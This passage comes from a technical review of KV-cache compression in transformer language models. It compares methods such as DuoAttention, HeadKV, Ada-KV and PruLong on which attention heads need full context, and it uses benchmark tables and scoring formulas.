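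On SAMSum, though, StreamingLLM scored 37.43 and H2O 39.73, compared with 33.10 for DuoAttention. With a 25% budget, StreamingLLM keeps roughly the latest quarter of the text for every head, while DuoAttention leaves three quarters of the heads with only 256 recent tokens. Summarizing a chat near the end of the prompt may require many heads to attend a little further back than that. These losses occurred even though the model processed its prompts in chunks of up to 32,000 tokens, which let the truncated heads attend to most of a typical LongBench text before their caches were cut.

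### Other ways of choosing the heads

Later comparisons don't support a general advantage for measuring damage. In *KVzip*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) went back to scoring heads by attention, but on a different task. They had the model repeat an 88,000-token book excerpt and scored each KV head by the largest attention weight that any of its query heads put on any token of the original. They then replaced DuoAttention's official gates with these scores, keeping the same million-token Llama-3-8B and the same method of truncating heads.

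With 40% or more of the cache kept, the attention scores gave better results on average over 12 benchmarks, and they took less than a minute to compute. They may have had a small advantage, because the excerpt came from SCBench, which supplied nine of the 12 benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suggest that repeating natural text is a more general task than recalling passkeys. They found that fewer heads scored highly on synthetic passkeys than on natural text, which suggests that a test with random strings can miss heads that other tasks use.

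The task used to measure attention can even reverse a result. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, gave each KV head a fixed budget based on its attention weights multiplied by the size of what the head writes. This accounts for the value vectors but not for the later layers. When they measured attention while the model repeated a text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1 on RULER with a quarter of the cache, compared with 95.7 for the full cache and 75.7 for a baseline that sets new budgets for each document. When they measured attention during ordinary reading, the fixed budgets consistently did worse than that baseline.

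It is even possible to rank heads without running the model. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, multiply a head's query and key matrices together and calculate the singular values of the product, which give the strength of each separate pattern that the head can match. If p_k is the share of the total strength that belongs to pattern k, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

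A head with ten equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 10, and a head with one dominant pattern has an effective rank close to 1. Yang and colleagues keep the full context for the half of each layer's KV heads that have the lowest effective ranks, on the theory that a head with a few dominant patterns serves to find specific information. They compared this ranking with DuoAttention on LongBench, using a random selection and the reverse of their ranking as controls.

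| KV heads with full context | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.10 | 48.65 |
| Half, by lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 |
| Half, by DuoAttention | 36.68 | 45.81 |
| Half, at random | 29.53 | 30.89 |
| Half, by highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 |

DuoAttention beat random selection by 7 and 15 points, so gates trained only on passkeys find heads that matter for other tasks. The ranking by weights alone scored about two points higher than DuoAttention. However, Yang and colleagues ran this test to promote their own method, and they keep the same number of heads in every layer, while DuoAttention's threshold lets the number vary. The difference between the two methods may not come only from how they rank heads. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that finding the necessary heads requires measuring damage directly.

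The random selection also helps to explain the code scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random half of the KV heads scored 52.88 on LongBench's code tasks, slightly above the full cache's 52.79. On the synthetic tasks, which include finding a passage, it scored only 31.83, compared with 67.43 for the full cache. Including the code tasks in an average therefore makes a poor selection look better than it is.

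Yang and colleagues' tests on Qasper are also relevant to the SAMSum result. Extending the recent window from 128 to 512 tokens raised the score only from 43.15 to 43.54 with half of the KV heads at full context, but from 37.01 to 42.95 with a quarter of them at full context. Xiao and colleagues had found almost no benefit from windows larger than 64 tokens in passkey tests, but such tests measure recall of exact words, not how much the other heads use text a few hundred tokens back.

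### Why shared KV heads raise the share

Xiao and colleagues found a larger share of retrieval heads in models with grouped-query attention. One reason is that a token's memory is freed only when every query head in the group discards it, as Go and Park point out.

The calculation that gave 48% for RazorAttention extends to any group size. If each query head needs full context with probability p, independently of the others in its group of G, the share of KV heads that must keep the whole text is

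1 − (1 − p)^G

Kim and colleagues give group sizes of 4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The formula gives these shares:

| Query heads that need full context | KV heads kept, no sharing | KV heads kept, groups of 4 | KV heads kept, groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 15% | 15% | 48% | 68% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 87% |

Two models could therefore have the same share of query heads that need distant text and still require very different amounts of cache. Wu and colleagues found similar shares of retrieval heads in models with and without shared KV heads, which is consistent with this.

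The independence assumption is probably wrong to some extent. Query heads in a group use the same keys and are trained together, so they may learn to do similar work. If 15% of query heads need full context and each group has four query heads, the share of KV heads that must keep full context ranges from 15%, when those query heads fill whole groups, to 60%, when no two are in the same group.

If query heads' needs are independent, keeping half of the KV heads, each shared by four query heads, would correspond to a need in about 16% of query heads. Sharing could therefore explain the whole difference between Llama-3-8B's 50% and Llama-2-7B's 25%. But the two models also differ in training and maximum length, and Llama-2-7B lost three points on LongBench at its setting, while Llama-3-8B lost nothing on average. A fair test would compare models that differ only in how many query heads share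 a cache, at settings where they lose the same amount of accuracy.

DuoAttention has only one gate for each group of query heads that share a KV head, so keeping a KV head doesn't show that every query head in its group needs distant text. In the example where 15% of query heads need distant text, groups of four give 48% of query heads full context, and fewer than a third of those need it. With groups of seven, only 22% of the query heads with full context need it.

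Yang and colleagues tried three ways of combining the effective ranks in a group, again on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 47.60 when they used the query head with the lowest effective rank, the one most likely to be a retrieval head, 47.55 when they used the group's average, and 45.82 when they used the head with the highest. We would expect this if one query head is enough to make a group worth keeping, but the near tie with the average does not show how much the other heads contribute. An experimenter could use an attention mask to hide the distant text from one query head at a time, which would save no memory but would test each head in a group separately.

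## Does it matter which heads get the space, or only that some get more?

RazorAttention and DuoAttention sort heads into two classes, those that keep the whole text and those that lose most or nearly all of it. Other methods give each head its own budget of cache entries and fill it with the tokens that seem most useful to that head. One head might keep 30 entries and another 1,000, from anywhere in the text.

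Several of these methods fill the budgets in the same way as SnapKV, which Yuhong Li and colleagues released in 2024. Once the model has read the prompt, SnapKV ranks the earlier entries in each head by the attention they receive from the last few prompt tokens, and evicts those below the cutoff. It smooths the attention weights over neighbouring tokens so that it keeps short passages rather than isolated words.

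SnapKV gives every head the same budget. If an unequal split of the same total works better, that may be because particular heads need more entries than others, or because it is enough for some heads to have a large budget, regardless of which ones.

### Space for heads with scattered attention

*Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) splits the budget within each layer according to how widely each head spreads its attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, most heads put nearly all their attention weight on a small share of the cache entries, such as 5%, but a few spread it over far more.

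Their method pools the attention weights of all the heads in a layer and picks the largest ones, up to the layer's total budget. Each head's budget is the number of its weights that were picked. Suppose a layer has two heads and room for four entries. Head A has weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and head B has 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. Giving each head two entries would preserve 0.95 + 0.58 = 1.53 of the total weight of 2. The four largest weights are 0.90, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22, so head A gets one entry and head B gets three, which preserves 1.70. As a safeguard, the method then moves each budget part of the way back towards an equal share.

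Feng and colleagues justify this with a bound on the change in the layer's output:

change ≤ 2C × (total attention weight on the evicted entries)

C is the largest contribution that any single value vector in the layer can make. Pooling the weights makes the bound as small as possible for a given total budget, but the paper acknowledges that a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller change. The bound also uses the same C for every head, so it ignores whether a head's output matters for the answer.

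By this measure, a head with 90% of its weight on one distant fact needs very little space, although RazorAttention would keep the full cache for such a head. Ada-KV's budgets therefore don't rank heads by how much they depend on distant text.

### Space for heads that find the answer

*Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents HeadKV, which instead gives more space to heads that attend to the right answer in a needle test. A simpler version, HeadKV-R, uses the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues found that this score works poorly for dividing space, because it counts only copying and is zero for nearly 70% of heads.

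The second version, HeadKV-R2, uses needles that require a simple inference. One needle gives John's age as 12 and Mary's as 13, then lists John's favourite thing as basketball and a smoothie and Mary's as a walk in Chaoyang Park and an espresso. The first question is about the younger one's favourite thing, so the needle also contains a wrong answer that looks much like the correct one. The second question is about the older one's, which makes Mary's answer correct. The two questions, each tested at five text lengths and ten positions, give 100 tests per model.

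The R2 score also counts attention differently. Let N be the number of tokens in the correct answer. At each of the N steps in which the model writes the answer, take the N largest attention weights of head h and add up those that fall anywhere inside the correct answer. The score is the average over the steps:

S_h = (1/N) Σ_t (sum of the top-N weights at step t that fall inside the correct answer)

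Suppose a head always puts 40% of its weight on the answer word after the one the model is writing, 30% on other answer words and 30% on an attention sink. Its retrieval score is zero because its largest weight never falls on the word the model is writing, but its R2 score is 0.7.

A head earns a "retrieval-reasoning" score by attending to the correct answer once the model has worked out which one it is. Despite the name, a head gets no credit for attending to "John is 12 years old", even if that helps the model compare the two children's ages.

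To turn scores into budgets, Fu and colleagues scale them to add up to 1 over all the heads in the model. Each head starts with the same budget b and gives b/β of it to a shared pool, where β is a number above 1 that they choose. The pool goes back to the heads in proportion to their scores:

B = (b/β) × (number of heads)

b_h = (b − b/β) + S_h × B

With 1,024 heads, b = 128 and β = 1.2, each head keeps about 21 entries and puts about 107 into the pool, which holds 109,227 in total. A head with a score of zero gets only its 21 entries, while a head with 1% of the total score also gets 1% of the pool, for a total of about 1,114. The average per head is still 128. Every head also keeps the last eight tokens of the prompt, which the method uses to select the other entries.

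Fu and colleagues tried eight values of β and reported the best. For Llama-3-8B with an average of 128 entries, HeadKV-R2 did best with β = 1.01, which guarantees each head little more than one entry beyond those last eight tokens. HeadKV-R did best with β = 1.5, which guarantees each head 43 such entries. A plausible reason is that many heads with a retrieval score of zero still need some distant entries, and the R2 score already allocates some to them.

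### Results with 128 entries per head

The table shows average scores on six question-answering datasets from LongBench. PyramidKV assigns larger budgets to the lower layers but gives every head in a layer the same budget. Ada-SnapKV is SnapKV with Ada-KV's budgets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, 64 entries | Llama-3-8B, 128 entries | Llama-3-8B, 1,024 entries | Mistral-7B, 128 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
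| SnapKV | 24.16 | 26.43 | 31.65 | 26.65 |
| PyramidKV | 23.06 | 26.20 | 31.49 | 26.42 |
| Ada-SnapKV | 26.41 | 28.52 | 32.31 | 28.09 |
| HeadKV-R | 28.32 | 30.38 | 32.68 | 31.01 |
| HeadKV-R2 | 29.76 | 32.00 | 32.95 | 31.41 |
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.90 | 32.90 | 32.98 |

With 128 entries per head, Llama-3-8B loses 6.47 points under SnapKV. Ada-KV's budgets recover about a third of that loss, HeadKV-R recovers 61%, and HeadKV-R2 recovers 86%. With 1,024 entries, SnapKV loses only 1.25 points, so the split between heads hardly matters.

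Nearly three quarters of HeadKV-R2's advantage over SnapKV comes from Qasper and MultiFieldQA-en, the two datasets with the shortest texts. On NarrativeQA, which has the longest texts, HeadKV-R2 scored 21.80, slightly below SnapKV's 22.11 and well below the full cache's 25.56.

Fu and colleagues also tested the new score with the old needles to separate the effects of the two changes. On Llama-3-8B, this version averaged 31.04, so the new score accounts for 0.66 of the 1.62 points between HeadKV-R and HeadKV-R2, and the new needles, which include an inference step, account for the other 0.96. On Mistral-7B, it averaged 31.02, practically the same as HeadKV-R, and the new needles added only 0.39 points.

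PyramidKV, which moves space between layers by a preset pattern, partly tests whether any unequal split helps. On question answering with Llama-3-8B, it does slightly worse than SnapKV, so the preset pattern doesn't help there. On the needle test, however, it raises the same model's score from 87.4 to 97.3, close to HeadKV-R2's 98.2. Finding one literal fact seems much less sensitive to how the space is divided. But PyramidKV's pattern differs from HeadKV's in more than its choice of heads, so a cleaner test would keep one set of budgets and assign them to the wrong heads.

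### The same budgets, shuffled

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran that test on Qwen3-0.6B in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, using RULER at about 8,000 tokens. They kept an average of 2,048 entries per KV head, a quarter of the text. A small trained network scored the entries within each head, and only the division of space between heads varied.

Their main method measures how much of the last prompt token's attention goes to the entries a head would keep. Each head in a layer gets the smallest budget that brings this retained attention up to a common target, and the target is adjusted until the budgets add up to the same total as an equal split. As a control, they shuffled the resulting budgets among the heads. They also tried a fixed table that gives each head its average budget over a set of sample texts.

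| Budgets | All 13 RULER tasks | Needle tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58.86 | 72.78 |
| Matched budgets, shuffled among the heads | 57.14 | 68.92 |
| Fixed table | 62.33 | 75.25 |
| Matched to the heads for each text | 67.60 | 86.17 |
| Full cache | 70.01 | 86.95 |

Equal budgets lose 11.15 points. Matching the budgets to the heads recovers 8.74 of those points, but shuffling the same budgets among the heads loses 1.72 more than equal budgets do. The gap of more than ten points between matched and shuffled budgets is far too large to be seed noise, since two matched runs with different seeds differed by only 0.28.

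The shuffled budgets would probably have done a little worse than equal ones even if all heads were alike, because extra entries bring diminishing returns. Suppose that, in every head, 100 entries preserve 60% of the attention, 200 preserve 80% and 300 preserve 90%. Two heads with 200 entries each preserve 80% on average, while a split of 100 and 300 preserves 75%. The shuffled result therefore rules out the idea that unequal budgets help by themselves, but the evidence that heads have different needs comes from the gain when budgets are matched to heads.

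Those needs differ widely. Under equal budgets, the best-covered head in a layer retained on average 27 percentage points more of its attention than the worst-covered head, and 61 points more in one layer.

The fixed table gets 40% of the gain from matching, so some heads need more space across many texts, though the best split also varies with the text. Even the matched budgets only moved space within a layer, so the experiment doesn't test HeadKV's transfers between layers. The model is also small, and it scored almost nothing on one of the 13 tasks whatever the budgets. Its results on another task were too erratic to interpret.

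Like Ada-KV, this method gives more space to heads with scattered attention. The control shows it matters which heads get the space, but it doesn't show that heads with small budgets don't need distant text. To test that, an experimenter would have to remove the few distant entries those heads still keep.

### Choosing entries after the question

Fu and colleagues calculate that HeadKV's 128 entries are 1.5% of the full cache, since inputs in these tests average 8,683 tokens. With those entries, HeadKV-R2 reaches 97% of the full cache's score. DuoAttention kept entries for the whole text in half of Llama-3-8B's KV heads. Why does HeadKV need so much less of the cache than DuoAttention?

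Part of the answer is how cache entries are counted. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 query heads but only 256 KV heads, and HeadKV's published pseudocode selects entries separately for each query head. Feng and colleagues point out that methods built this way first copy the shared cache for each query head, which gives up the saving from grouped-query attention. Storing 128 entries for each of 1,024 query heads takes 131,072 entries. The model's real cache for 8,683 tokens has 256 × 8,683, or about 2.2 million, so the true share of the cache kept is closer to 6%. Feng and colleagues avoid the copying by averaging the attention weights within each group and selecting entries once per KV head.

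Even 6% is far less than half, mainly because HeadKV evicts entries after the model has read the question. In these tests the question comes near the end of the prompt, so the last eight tokens already attend to the relevant passages, and a head can discard nearly everything else. DuoAttention sets what each head keeps before the text or question is available, so a head that may have to find any fact must keep every entry.

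Suppose a text contains 100 facts, and a head needs ten entries to retrieve any one of them. Ten entries are enough if the question is known, but the head needs 1,000 if the question could be about any of the facts. The head depends on distant text in both cases, and ten entries is only the amount that one question requires. So HeadKV's small budgets are compatible with DuoAttention's finding that many heads need access to the whole text.

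Keeping a small selection of cache entries works less well when the prompt doesn't point to particular passages. On GovReport, which involves summarizing long reports, Llama-3-8B scored 21.76 with HeadKV-R2 and 128 entries, and 28.71 with the full cache.

HeadKV also cuts the cache only after prefill, when the model may already have gathered much of the answer. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) shows how much the timing of the cut can matter. On 16 LongBench datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.22 with SnapKV keeping 128 cache entries. The score rose to 46.33 when the model took one decoding step with the full cache before the same eviction. Choosing the entries by the attention of the first answer tokens, instead of the last prompt tokens, added only another 0.04.

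That four-point gain is about as large as the gain from HeadKV's budgets. HeadKV-R2 beat SnapKV by an average of 3.4 points over 16 LongBench datasets on Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models. Still, a low score under equal budgets doesn't necessarily mean the wrong heads got the space. Some of the damage occurs because the cut comes just before the model begins its answer, and many LongBench answers are only a few words long.

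### When the question comes later

Hiding the question until after the cut removes HeadKV's main advantage. Feng and colleagues tested SnapKV and Ada-SnapKV both ways on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | SnapKV | Ada-SnapKV |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench, 1,024 entries, question known | 47.84 | 48.16 |
| LongBench, 1,024 entries, question hidden | 37.56 | 37.99 |
| RULER at 16,000 tokens, 80% of the cache, question hidden | 87.59 | 92.67 |
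| RULER at 16,000 tokens, 20% of the cache, question hidden | 44.02 | 53.29 |

On LongBench, hiding the question lowers scores by about ten points, while using adapted instead of equal budgets changes them by less than half a point. The split between heads matters much more on RULER, where adapted budgets add nine points at the smallest cache size. On one of RULER's harder needle tasks, with 80% of the cache, SnapKV scored 62.4 and Ada-SnapKV scored 97.6.

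SnapKV does badly here partly because it wasn't designed for this use. *RestoreKV* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which ranks entries by the attention of the document's last 32 tokens instead of the question, and so keeps whatever was relevant to the document's closing words. In *Compactor* (2025), the RULER scores of SnapKV, PyramidKV and H2O fell roughly in proportion to the share of the cache they kept. This is about what we would expect if the entries a question needs survived no more often than the others. Compactor, which was built for hidden questions, kept 87.6% of the full score with half the cache and 59.5% with a tenth.

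A follow-up question creates the same problem. Kim and colleagues tested SnapKV with Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a dataset with several questions about each passage. SnapKV did well when it reprocessed the passage and selected cache entries again for each question, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it reused the first question's selection for the rest. They also found that many entries that received high attention for one question received very little for another about the same passage.

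KVzip uses a text-repetition task to choose which cache entries to keep before the model sees any question. It could evict up to 70% of the cache with little loss of accuracy. The remaining 30% has to work for every later question, and is about five times the 6% that HeadKV needs for one question. The tasks and models differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much more space is needed when the question isn't known in advance.

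Gu and colleagues also compressed the cache before the question in their main RULER tests. At about 8,000 tokens, with a quarter of the cache kept, Qwen3-8B scored 35.13 with SnapKV, 90.14 with their full method and 93.86 with the full cache. Their method combines trained scores with matched budgets and a summary of the evicted entries, so not all of the gain comes from the budgets. At 16,000 tokens, the method scored 80.93, against 92.96 for the full cache, even though it kept twice as many entries as at 8,000.

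At 8,000 tokens, their method lost the most on a task where the model must find one record among 125 others with the same format. It scored 73.00, compared with 99.60 for the full cache. Before the question arrives, any record could be the one the model has to find, so the method can safely discard little from the caches of the heads that retrieve them.

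## Which tasks fail first when fewer heads see the whole text?

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of compression methods, points out that a model with a smaller cache can keep its average score while some of its abilities get much worse. To find these abilities, researchers have to test the same cuts on many tasks and score each one separately. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton did this in June 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21 datasets.

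Most of the datasets come from HELMET, with average prompts of 85,000 to 121,000 tokens and mostly short answers. The others come from LongProc. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) describes LongProc's tasks as requiring a model to combine scattered information into long structured outputs. In the Princeton tests, each truncated head kept the first 128 tokens and the latest 1,024. The model read its prompts in chunks of up to 32,768 tokens and trimmed the truncated heads' caches after each chunk, so these heads lost distant text before the model had finished reading the prompt.

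### Measuring the cache over time

Bhaskar and colleagues compare methods by their KV footprint, which depends on how many cache entries a method holds and for how long. They count the entries not evicted at each token, add up these counts over the prompt and answer, and divide by the same sum for the full cache. For an eight-token text, the full cache's sum for one head is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, so a method whose sum is 26 has a footprint of 72%.

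The critical KV footprint is the smallest footprint at which a method reaches 90% of the full-cache score on a task. The team ran each method at settings ten percentage points apart and interpolated between them, so differences of one or two points mean little.

### Choosing heads by next-token prediction

The same paper introduces PruLong, which sorts heads into the same two types as DuoAttention. DuoAttention trains its gates to reproduce the original model's final vectors on texts with hidden passkeys. PruLong instead trains on natural text, including books and code repositories, and measures how well the model with truncated heads predicts the next token.

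PruLong avoids the mismatch caused by rounding DuoAttention's gates. It gives each KV head a probability of keeping full context and draws a mask z from it at each training step. The draws are often exactly 0 or 1, but they are computed with a smooth formula, so gradient descent can still adjust the probabilities.

Binary masks help training choose between two heads that can replace each other. Two DuoAttention gates of 0.5 may together replace one full-context head. But if two PruLong masks each have a 50% chance of being 1, a quarter of the draws leave both heads without the full context, and the model predicts worse. Training therefore favours moving one probability to 1 and the other to 0, which avoids this damage at the same expected sparsity.

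The total loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_{n+1} | x_1 … x_n; z) + λ₁(s − t) + λ₂(s − t)²

where N is the number of predicted tokens, s is the expected head sparsity and t is the target. (The published formula omits the minus sign that the prediction loss needs.) Training adjusts the mask probabilities to lower L. At the same time it adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise L, which makes missing the target more and more costly. The target climbs from zero to its final value over the first 800 of 1,000 steps. Each step covers about a million tokens, and the model's own weights stay fixed. At the end, the heads with the highest probabilities keep full context.

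### Critical footprints by task

The footprints in the table are from Bhaskar and colleagues. The last two columns show how many KV heads had full context at that point, as estimated from the footprints.

| Task | Average prompt (tokens) | Critical footprint, DuoAttention | Critical footprint, PruLong | Full-context heads, DuoAttention | Full-context heads, PruLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying from many examples | 106,000 | 49% | 38% | 25% | 10% |
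| Retrieval-augmented answering | 119,000 | 49% | 37% | 30% | 15% |
| Recall | 99,000 | 58% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Questions on long documents | 111,000 | 60% | 49% | 45% | 30% |
| Summarization | 107,000 | 63% | 59% | 45% | 40% |
| Re-ranking | 85,000 | 69% | 61% | 50% | 40% |
| HTML extraction | 25,000 | 87% | 83% | 55% | 40% |
| Travel planning | 6,000 | 91% | 93% | 80% | 85% |

The recall tasks hide keys and values among many similar ones. In retrieval-augmented answering, the prompt contains passages from a search, and the model uses them to answer a factual question. In re-ranking, it sorts such passages by relevance. In HTML extraction, it turns a web page's contents into a table, and in travel planning, it produces an itinerary for several cities under a set of constraints.

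A footprint is not a share of heads, because even a truncated head holds many entries before the first cut. If such a head has a footprint of f, and a share p of the heads has full context, the total footprint is F = p + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = (F − f) / (1 − f)

In travel planning, the average prompt has 6,000 tokens and the answer has about 3,000. The prompt fits into one chunk, so every head sees all of it. A full-context head accumulates about 9,000²/2 = 40.5 million entries over the whole run. A truncated head accumulates 6,000²/2 = 18 million during the prompt and 3,000 × 1,152 = 3.5 million during the answer, so its footprint f is 53% of a full-context head's. A total footprint of 93% therefore means that about 85% of the heads had full context. For recall, where prompts are much longer, f is only about 34%.

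Converting footprint to share of heads changes the order of the tasks. HTML extraction looks almost as demanding as travel planning by footprint, but close to summarization and re-ranking by share of heads. Its estimated share is the least certain, because a small error in the footprint changes the result a lot. A direct test suggests that the true share is even lower. With 30% of heads at full context and smaller prompt chunks, PruLong scored 30.2 on HTML extraction, 92% of the full model's 32.9.

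Travel planning fails long before the other tasks, even though it has by far the shortest prompts. The truncated heads could attend to the entire prompt during prefill and lost access to most of it only when the model began to write. The failure must therefore come from what these heads can no longer attend to during the answer, when the model has to keep returning to the constraints and its earlier choices.

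The scoring probably makes the failure look more sudden. *Cache What Lasts* describes a program that checks each itinerary as a whole, while HTML extraction gets credit for each correct row. Suppose a plan has ten independent decisions, all of which must be right. If the model gets each one right 94.2% of the time, 55% of its plans pass. At 90.8% per decision, only 38% pass. These pass rates match the scores of the full model and of PruLong with 30% of heads at full context, so a loss of about three points per decision would be enough to explain the fall. Reasoning models may have a related weakness, since *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that head selections designed for retrieval fail to protect the heads that reasoning needs.

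The order in which tasks fail also depends on the method. Bhaskar and colleagues adapted PyramidKV to select entries after every chunk, based on the last 64 tokens of the prompt, so every head could keep some distant text. This version needed a footprint of less than 36% for retrieval-augmented answering, classification from examples and questions on long documents, and 49% for summarization, all at or below PruLong's figures. But it needed 64% for recall, 94% for re-ranking and 97% for HTML extraction. Putting everything on a web page into a table requires far more of the page than can be selected using the end of the prompt.

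### The same number of heads, chosen differently

To compare the head selections more directly, the Princeton team truncated 70% of the KV heads and reduced the prompt chunks to 8,192 tokens. They also swapped the two methods' training texts to separate the effect of the texts from that of the training procedure.

| Task | Full cache | DuoAttention, passkeys | DuoAttention, natural text | PruLong, passkeys | PruLong, natural text |
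|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.2 | 49.2 | 38.6 | 65.2 | 91.4 |
| Retrieval-augmented answering | 59.5 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 61.1 |
| Re-ranking | 14.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Classifying from many examples | 83.9 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| HTML extraction | 32.9 | 18.3 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 30.2 |
| Travel planning | 55.0 | 22.0 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 |

With its usual passkey training, DuoAttention loses almost half of the recall score, while PruLong loses only 4%. Both methods keep the same number of heads and give the remaining heads the same window. The paper's appendix reports another set of runs at 70% sparsity, in which DuoAttention scored 59.75 on recall and PruLong scored 92.50. The gap in those runs is 33 points, compared with 42 in the first set.

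The gap depends on both the training texts and the procedure. Switching DuoAttention to natural text lowers its recall by about 11 points, and switching to PruLong's procedure while keeping the passkeys raises it by 16, but making both changes raises it by 42. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that passkeys can miss heads that other tasks need. Natural text exercises more abilities, but its signal may be too weak or noisy for DuoAttention's procedure. Training DuoAttention on natural text for four times as long barely changed its recall.

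In travel planning, by contrast, training on natural text raises the score from about 22 to 43 with DuoAttention and to 38 with PruLong, so most of the gain comes from the texts. But longer or more realistic training data doesn't always help. Training PruLong on Context Synthesis, a dataset of long-context instructions, lowered recall to 21.6 and HTML extraction to 3.4.

PruLong's recall score of 91.4 shows that recall does not need full context in far more than 30% of heads, although DuoAttention's 49.2 alone might have suggested that it does. A collapse in score shows only that one particular set of heads is insufficient, and another set of the same size may still work. Llama-3.1-8B has 256 KV heads, and there are more than 10^66 ways to keep 77 of them, so it is impossible to test every set to rule out a better one.

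If a model does well on a task with 30% of its heads at full context, the task needs at most that share. The shares in the first table are upper limits on what each task needs, apart from the error in estimating them. A low score is less informative, because the method may have picked the wrong heads. For re-ranking, PruLong scored eight times as high as DuoAttention but reached only 54% of the full score. This could mean that the task needs more heads or that PruLong also picked some of the wrong ones.

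The best choice of heads may also depend on how many can see the whole text. Masks that PruLong trained for other sparsities did worse at 70% than masks trained for 70%. If one ranking of heads were right at every sparsity, the sparsity used in training should make little difference.

The share of heads that need full context also depends on what the truncated heads keep. DuoAttention, which reduces the truncated heads to sinks and a recent window, declines on the needle test when fewer than 30% of heads have full context. CateKV doesn't reduce them this way, and it stays close to the full score with 10%.

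*LKV* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) learns how much cache to give each KV head, rather than choosing only between full and truncated heads. It gives every head an adjustable score, uses the scores to divide a fixed total across the whole model, and trains the resulting budgets to reproduce the full model's output. A small network for each head, trained along with the budgets, selects which entries to keep. With 15% of the cache, the method came close to the full-cache score on LongBench. In the paper's analysis, the learned budgets contributed more of the gain than the learned selection of entries, which is further evidence that hand-made rules for dividing the cache can make a model appear to need more of it than it does.

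### Finding heads with a summarization test

If selection matters this much, a test that involves more than finding a needle might identify better heads. In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) join several short documents into one long text. The model has to count the documents and list keywords for each. For every keyword in its answer, the researchers look at how strongly each head attends to the same word in the right document. The score of head h is

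I_h = (1/c) Σ_m (1/|K_m|) Σ_j max_n A_h(j, n)

where c is the number of documents, K_m is the set of keyword tokens for document m, and A_h(j, n) is the head's attention from keyword j in the answer to its n-th occurrence in that document. The largest such weight counts for each keyword.

A head scores high when it attends to a word the model is about to repeat. The score resembles the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues, but it uses the attention weight itself and draws the words from a whole collection of documents. A head that helps the model grasp a document's topic without attending to a particular keyword gets no credit.

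Liu and colleagues divide the cache space for the middle of the text, between the first tokens and the recent window, among the heads in proportion to these scores. If a head's share exceeds the length of the middle, they pass the excess to other high-scoring heads. They tested the method mainly on MRCR, in which a model must find information in a long conversation. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which they first trained further on similar tasks.

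| Cache | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 99.16 | 96.38 | 63.84 |
| SGD-KV, 25% of the cache | 91.30 | 87.19 | 48.86 |
| HeadKV, 25% of the cache | 82.27 | 74.81 | 44.36 |
| Full context in the top 25% of heads by HeadKV's R2 score | 97.09 | 89.82 | 39.10 |
| Full context in the top 25% by summarization score | 92.11 | 79.55 | 28.45 |
| Full context in the bottom 75% by summarization score | 45.62 | 5.69 | 6.26 |

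The last row shows the reverse cut, which truncates the top-scoring quarter of the heads and leaves the rest whole. At 128,000 tokens, this lowers the model's score by 91 points. Truncating the other three quarters instead lowers it by 17 points, even though it affects three times as many heads. This is strong evidence that finding information in these conversations requires at least some of the top-scoring heads to see distant text.

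When each head gets either full or truncated context, choosing the full-context quarter by HeadKV's R2 score works better at all three lengths than choosing it by the summarization score. The summarization test therefore isn't clearly better at finding heads that need the whole text. (Liu and colleagues label the R2 results DuoAttention, but they chose the heads by R2 score rather than by training gates.) The summarization score does better than R2 when it is used to set a separate budget for each head, perhaps because it ranks the heads in the middle of the list more usefully.

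The lower-scoring heads also matter more as texts get longer. When Liu and colleagues kept no distant entries for heads with below-average scores and gave that space to the other heads, results improved up to 32,000 tokens and hardly changed at 64,000 or 128,000. The score fell from 83.29 to 70.03 at 256,000 tokens and from 48.86 to 32.22 at 512,000.

On two other benchmarks, the choice between SGD-KV's and HeadKV's head scores made little difference. On ETHIC, which requires information from much of the text, Qwen3-32B averaged 28.38 with SGD-KV, 28.19 with HeadKV and 28.53 with the full cache. On BABILong, which hides reasoning questions in long texts, both methods stayed within about a point of the full-cache score. The name "summarization heads" refers to how Liu and colleagues found the heads. None of the reported tests has the model write an ordinary summary, so they don't show whether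 summarization fails without those heads.

### Scoring heads by their mistakes

*REAL* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method in *SurfaceLogicKV* (Li and Song, 2025) and takes account of attention to the wrong places. Its needles contain tempting wrong answers. For example, one question is how many eggs a chef bought. The right answer is half a dozen, but the needle also mentions eight eggs from the fridge and a frying time of three minutes.

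In the 2025 version, the score depends on each head's K largest attention weights. Let O be the weight among them that falls on the needle, D the weight among them that falls elsewhere, and S the needle's remaining weight, outside the top K. Two ratios measure how much of the strongest attention reaches the needle and how much of the needle's attention is strong:

r₁ = O / (O + D) and r₂ = O / (O + S)

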